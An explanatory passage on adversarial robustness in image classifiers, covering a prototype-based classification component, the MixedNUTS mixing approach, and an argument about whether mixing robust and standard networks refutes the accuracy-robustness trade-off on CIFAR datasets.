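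*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) changes how a robust network turns its internal features into an answer. It adds a component that classifies a picture by its distance from prototypes, which are representative points for each class. The component combines prototypes computed from the current batch of pictures with others computed from the whole dataset. The paper reports better robustness for several leading models after minimal fine-tuning. Like MixedNUTS, the design can obscure gradients, so its developers had to build a special attack to test it.

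### Does a mixture refute the trade-off?

A mixture with a fixed weight is itself a classifier, so theorems about all classifiers, such as the one by Tsipras and colleagues, apply to it.

If the classes are well separated, however, correcting mistakes on unmodified pictures need not reduce robustness. Suppose a robust classifier mislabels an unmodified picture x, and someone corrects its answer at that exact point only. This could make the classifier less robust at another picture z, which it had labeled robustly, only if x is within ε of z. But then the classifier had given x the same label as z. That label was wrong for x, so x and z would be within ε of each other but belong to different classes. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured rule this out for the CIFAR-10 pictures they compared.

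Mixing approximates this kind of correction by using the standard network's better answers. It loses some robustness because it cannot reliably distinguish an unmodified picture with a small margin from an attacked one. The pictures whose classifications it corrects also remain easy to attack. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS fails under attack on 58% of the test pictures, slightly more than its robust component does.

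The results show that a CIFAR-100 classifier with about 42% robust accuracy can have more than 75% standard accuracy. A trade-off could still exist at some higher level. The robust network may be far below the best achievable combination of the two accuracies, in which case a mixture can raise one while barely lowering the other, even if this is impossible for the best classifiers.
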